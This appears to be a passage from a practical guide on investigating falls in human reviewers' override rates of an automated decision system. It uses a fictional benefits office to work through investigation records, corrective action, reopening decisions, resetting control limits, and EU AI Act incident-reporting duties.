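The interviewer should ask about particular cases. With the original screen in front of her, a reviewer can explain what she looked at first, what would have made her disagree and what she would have had to do to record an override. If the interviewer asks "What happens after you override?", he may learn that a supervisor queries every override. If he asks "Why have you stopped overriding?", he assumes that she has and invites her to defend herself.

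The interviewer should talk to reviewers separately, before showing them the chart, so that they do not all adopt the same explanation. The interviews should include reviewers whose override rates did not change, since they may have ignored a new instruction or never received it. The interviewer should also talk to supervisors. If five reviewers say that their manager told them to clear the backlog by Friday, the manager's email from that week is better evidence than anyone's memory.

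Reviewers will speak more freely if the organisation keeps these interviews separate from disciplinary proceedings. It should tell them at the start how it will use their answers and what conduct, such as deliberate falsification, could still lead to discipline. If the evidence suggests misconduct by one person, the interviewer should stop and refer the matter to a formal process in which that person can have a representative.

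### Acting before the cause is known

An investigation may take a month, and people can suffer serious harm in that time. The organisation should decide on temporary protection at the start, based on the harm that could occur if the worst plausible explanation is true. A benefits office can hold back debt letters for a week with little disruption. A detention centre that has found one youth in custody because of someone else's conviction can check the identity on every other file that day, before anyone knows how the system confused the two records.

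In the month with 12 overrides, a second check of the 388 accepted cases would reduce errors on average if the chance that checking had lapsed was above about 30%. If checking had lapsed, those cases would contain about 32 mistakes. A second reviewer as good as those at launch would correct about 20 of them and wrongly change about seven correct decisions, leaving about 13 fewer errors. If the system had improved instead, the second reviewer would correct about two mistakes and introduce about eight, leaving slightly more errors than before.

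This estimate is somewhat generous, because mistakes that one person missed are likely to be harder for the next person to spot. But asking a third person to settle disagreements would prevent many of the wrong changes. At nine minutes a case, the check would take about 58 hours a month, so a short-staffed office could limit it to decisions that reduce or refuse a payment. If the second check is blind, it can also serve as the re-review.

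Suspending the system is a bigger step but not always the cautious one. In the knee-scan trial, withdrawing the system's advice because it sometimes misled clinicians would have more than tripled their mistakes. Suspension is justified when the system has a serious fault that reviewers cannot see, or when its mistakes do irreversible harm and a second check cannot catch them in time. The organisation also needs enough trained staff to decide cases without the system. If the fault affects only one type of case, the organisation can suspend recommendations for that type and keep the rest.

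Temporary measures themselves change the override rate, because reviewers who know that someone will check their work may become more careful or leave the checking to that person. Investigators should record when each measure began and draw the re-review sample from cases decided before that date.

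## Recording the findings, correcting the cause and resetting the expected rate

An office that investigates a deviation should record its findings in enough detail that someone who was not involved can check the conclusion. The record also helps the next investigator, because a rate that has fallen once may fall again for the same reason.

### The investigation record

For example, the fictional benefits office expected 32 overrides in 400 cases and recorded 12. Its re-review pointed to a lapse in checking after two of its ten reviewers left.

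| Item | What to record | The office's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and date | The figure or event, and when someone noticed it | 12 overrides in 400 cases in May (3%). An analyst noticed on 2 June. |
| Expected range and basis | The limits in force at the time and where they came from | 16 to 48 overrides, or 8% plus or minus three standard errors. The 8% comes from the 1,000-case pilot. |
| Data examined | Sources, dates and sample sizes | May's log and review times, all 12 overrides, and blind re-review of a random 200 of the 388 accepted cases |
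| Explanations rejected | Each one, with the evidence against it | Counting error: a recount also gave 12. Case mix: still 20% complex. Better system: 15 errors in the 200 cases, not the expected two. One careless reviewer: the errors came from the whole team. |
| Finding | The cause, and the size of its effect | Reviewers caught about 22% of wrong recommendations instead of 62%. Caseloads had risen from 40 to 50. |
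| Confidence | A separate judgement for each part of the finding | High that checking lapsed, moderate that workload was the cause |
| People affected | Known and estimated numbers, and when the office learned of the harm | 19 claimants known on 19 June, and probably about 14 more among the 188 accepted cases not yet re-reviewed |
| Action, owner and deadline | One named person for each action | Claims manager: correct the 19 decisions by 3 July and re-review the other 188 cases by 17 July. Operations director: borrow two reviewers from 1 July. |
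| Closing test | The result that will show the correction worked | Reviewers catch at least 20 of 40 seeded mistakes in August and September |
| Approval | Someone outside the team | Head of internal audit, 26 June |

Of the 19 known claimants, 15 had wrong recommendations that reviewers accepted, and four had correct recommendations that reviewers overrode. The figure of 14 other claimants is an estimate, and the true number is probably between nine and 23.

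The office is less sure of the cause than of the lapse because the supplier installed a new version of the system in the same month, and the new version may have made mistakes harder to spot. Because of this uncertainty, the rejected explanations are worth keeping. If overrides fall again in November, the next investigator can see that the office never ran the old and new versions side by side, and can start with that comparison.

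### Recording a decision not to investigate

A decision to take no action needs a record too, though a short one is enough. At the large benefits agency where the rate rose from 8% to 8.5%, it might read:

> There were 3,400 overrides in 40,000 cases in May, above the highest normal figure of 3,362. The rise is similar in every team and in both directions. Audited precision is 77.5%, so the 200 extra overrides probably prevented about 110 more errors than they caused. The head of quality decided on 4 June not to investigate, but will reconsider if precision falls below 50% or successful appeals rise. The next check is on 2 July.

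Under the three-level scheme, a second signal within six months leads to a review, but only if someone recorded the first. These records also make it easier to notice a repeated excuse, such as the one Mid Staffordshire gave about data coding. A manager who reads the same explanation for the third time should ask for proof.

### Matching the correction to the cause

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between correcting a single output and changing the system, the task, the people or the organisation to prevent future harm. The benefits office needs to do both. Correcting 19 decisions helps those claimants, but if caseloads stay at 50, there will probably be about as many errors in June as in May.

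| Cause | Correction | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes more mistakes | Repair or retrain it | Run the old and new versions on the same cases with known answers, including some that the old version got right |
| The cut-off is in the wrong place | Change the threshold | Count errors in each direction among cases near the new cut-off |
| Reviewers disagree about when to override | Rewrite the override criteria | Give several reviewers the same 30 files before and after, and compare how often they agree |
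| Reviewers lack time | Reduce the caseload | Measure the detection rate with seeded test cases |
| Reviewers do not recognise a type of mistake | Train them | Three months later, seed that type of mistake in cases the trainer did not use |
| Past decisions are wrong | Reopen them | Ask someone else to re-review a sample, and count how many people have received a corrected decision |

The supplier should retrain the system on the re-reviewed cases rather than on May's final decisions. About 33 of those 400 decisions are wrong, and a version trained on them might repeat the same mistakes.

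Changing a threshold or a score can make overrides disappear without improving any decision. If Kansas raised the score for gun possession from 8 points to 14, the form would recommend detention in all 60 of the firearm cases that Sedgwick County's staff overrode in 2021. The county's override rate could fall from 11.2% to 1.6% with hardly any change in who was in custody. The form would also recommend detention for any youth with a gun whom staff had sent home. The lower rate would show only that the form's recommendations matched staff decisions more often, so the county would need to look at what happened to the youths to know whether the decisions had improved.

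If an office cuts caseloads, trains reviewers and updates the system in the same week, it will not know which change worked. Where errors do serious harm, it should make all the changes at once anyway. Otherwise, it can correct the most likely cause first and measure the result before correcting the next.

### Reopening past decisions

If an investigation corrected only the errors in its sample, about 14 of the benefits office's claimants would still have a wrong decision. The office should therefore re-review the other 188 accepted cases, which takes about 44 hours at 14 minutes each. At May's error rate, that is about three hours of review for each wrong decision found.

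The office should also look back to the last date when it had good evidence that reviewers were checking properly. The two reviewers left at the start of May, but if the last audit was in January, nobody knows how well the team checked cases in the three months between. Rechecking a sample from each month would show whether to reopen the rest. The office should start with refusals and reductions, because those claimants may be short of money now.

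Some of the mistakes will have favoured the claimant. Before it reopens any files, the office should decide whether to reclaim overpayments. Otherwise, claimants who did nothing wrong may end up in debt because the office was short of staff.

### When to close the case

The case should stay open after the actions are completed until there is evidence that they worked. If the benefits office seeds one case in 20 for two months, it will have 40 results. A team whose detection rate has returned to 62% will catch at least 20 of the mistakes about 95% of the time, and a team still at 22% almost never will. A team that has recovered only to 45% would catch at least 20 about a third of the time, so the office should continue seeding cases at a lower rate after closure.

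The closing test also checks whether the investigation found the right cause. If caseloads are back to 40 and reviewers still miss most of the seeded mistakes, workload was not the main cause and the investigation should reopen. Someone outside the team should decide whether the test has been passed, since the team's manager has an interest in closing the case.

### When to reset the expected range

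An office may reset the expected range when it knows why the override rate has changed, expects the cause to last and has measured the new error and detection rates. A new version of the system, a change in the law or a better estimate from a larger audit can justify a reset. A heavier caseload does not justify one, even if it is permanent, because the office would then be treating missed errors as normal.

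Suppose the benefits office had found that the new version really was better, with an error rate of 2.5%. The expected override rate would be 3%, and the limits for 400 cases would be about 0.4% and 5.6%. The office should treat these limits as provisional because the evidence would be two errors in 200 accepted cases, which is consistent with a true rate from 0.3% to 3.6%. A few months of audits would narrow that range.

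Suppose the office adopts the same limits without finding the cause, because 3% is its recent rate. If the reviewers later start checking properly again and the rate returns to 8%, the chart will flag the improvement as a problem.

Resetting the range to last year's average does similar damage more slowly.

| Year | Expected rate | Lower limit for 400 cases | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3.9% | 6% |
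| 2 | 6% | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 1.4% | 3% |

Few months in any of these years would give a signal, even though the rate fell from 8% to 3%. With the original limits, most months in the third year would give one.

If an investigation does not find the cause, the office should leave the range unchanged, record the cause as unknown and set a date to look again. When it does reset the range, it should record the old limits, the reason, the date and who approved the change. Plotting the old and new limits together for a few months makes it easier for others to question the new ones.

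### What happens when the rate becomes a target

A manager who sees 12 overrides where there should be 32 may tell the team to override more. If reviewers have no more time than before, the easiest way to comply is to override another 20 cases more or less at random. Only one or two of those recommendations would be wrong, so the other 18 or so overrides would turn correct decisions into errors. The override rate would return to 8%, but wrong decisions would rise from about 33 to 50.

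A ceiling on the override rate causes the opposite problem. A careful reviewer with a small caseload will sometimes exceed it by chance, and to stay under it she would have to accept recommendations she believed were wrong.

Direct evidence about targets for override rates is scarce, but other pressures have affected how people use recommendations. Volume targets weakened checking in the Robodebt scheme, and competitive elections made US judges more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Neither case involved a target override rate, so they support the concern about such targets but don't show how large the effect would be.

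Staff who work to a target may produce figures that vary too little. If eight reviewers each have 50 cases in a month and a true override rate of 8%, the chance that all eight record exactly four overrides is about three in a million. Overrides that cluster in the last days of the month are another warning sign.

An office can still use the override rate to decide where to investigate, provided that nobody's pay, appraisal or workload depends on it. It should judge a team's work by the errors that remain after review. But if staff face an awkward conversation after every month with a low rate, they may treat the lower limit as a target even under this policy. To reduce this risk, the office can also check the work of randomly chosen reviewers with normal rates, so that a normal rate does not exempt anyone from questions.

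### Fairness to reviewers

Reviewers should know what the office records about them, who can see it and what might follow from it. Before drawing conclusions about a reviewer, the office should adjust the figures for case mix and let the reviewer explain particular decisions with access to the files. The investigation record can refer to the team or use codes instead of names, since many people may read it and most need to know only the cause.

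Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the ability to do so. The benefits office's reviewers are in roughly that position. They accepted the wrong recommendations, but someone else decided not to replace the two colleagues who left. Training the reviewers or giving them warnings would not change that decision.

### Reporting harm under the EU AI Act

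When an investigation finds harm, the organisation may have to tell others before it has finished. Article 73 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator responsible, in the country where the incident occurred. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, a Polish newspaper article, lists four kinds of serious incident:

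- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The decisions behind a fall in the override rate may be serious incidents, even though the fall itself is not. The definition of a serious incident covers harm to which the system led "directly or indirectly". Gazeta Prawna explains that this can include harm that occurs because a person acted on a faulty output, so a case can still qualify even if a reviewer approved the decision.

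Providers must report an incident as soon as they establish a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after they become aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An investigation into an override rate can take longer than 15 days, but Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. The investigation record should include the date on which the organisation learned of the harm, because the time limit runs from then. That date may be weeks after the signal.

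Deployers have their own duty under Article 26(5), which Gazeta Prawna summarises as monitoring the system and reporting risks and serious incidents to the provider and other relevant bodies. A benefits office that bought its system would normally be a deployer, and should agree with the supplier in advance whom to contact, because the supplier may need the office's records to write its report. Infor's *AI popełniła poważny błąd*, an article on a Polish employment site, says investigators may need to establish what data the system received, what it produced, who saw the result, how they interpreted it and what they did next. A good override log contains most of this, but may not show how the reviewer interpreted the result.

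After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that replaces a faulty version overnight could break this rule, even if it means well.

### When these duties apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Article 26 to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, the same dates as the Act's logging rules. It did not postpone Article 73, which took effect on 2 August 2026.

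Article 73 may have little practical effect for now. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect will generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which would include many benefits systems, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

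According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Commission had also not published its final guidance on Article 73 by July 2026, and several countries had yet to appoint some of the authorities that will supervise AI systems. Organisations will still have people to compensate and errors to correct before the legal deadline, so it makes sense to follow the reporting steps voluntarily until then.

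### Comparison with older regimes

Medical devices already have their own EU rules. For AI systems that are devices or safety components of devices, Article 73(10) of the AI Act limits reports under the Act to breaches of fundamental rights. If a scan-reading system missed a tumour, for example, the manufacturer's duty to report the injury would come under device law. If the system missed tumours more often in women than in men, the manufacturer might also have to report under the AI Act.

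EU rules for banks' internal risk models date from 2006 and are more specific about what should follow a finding. The European Banking Authority (EBA) expects a bank's response to fit the type and severity of the deficiency. The bank may redevelop the model, recalibrate it or analyse it further. The EBA's guidelines describe a cycle in which a model is independently validated, and approved by the supervisor if necessary, before the bank uses it. A benefits office could copy this by having someone other than the supplier test a repaired system before it makes recommendations on real claims.

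Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report that follows an incomplete one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, sets deadlines for each report on a security flaw that attackers are exploiting, including the final one. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the manufacturer must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a correction becomes available. An office could adopt a similar rule for its own investigations, with a short first notice to senior managers and a final report due two weeks after the closing test.
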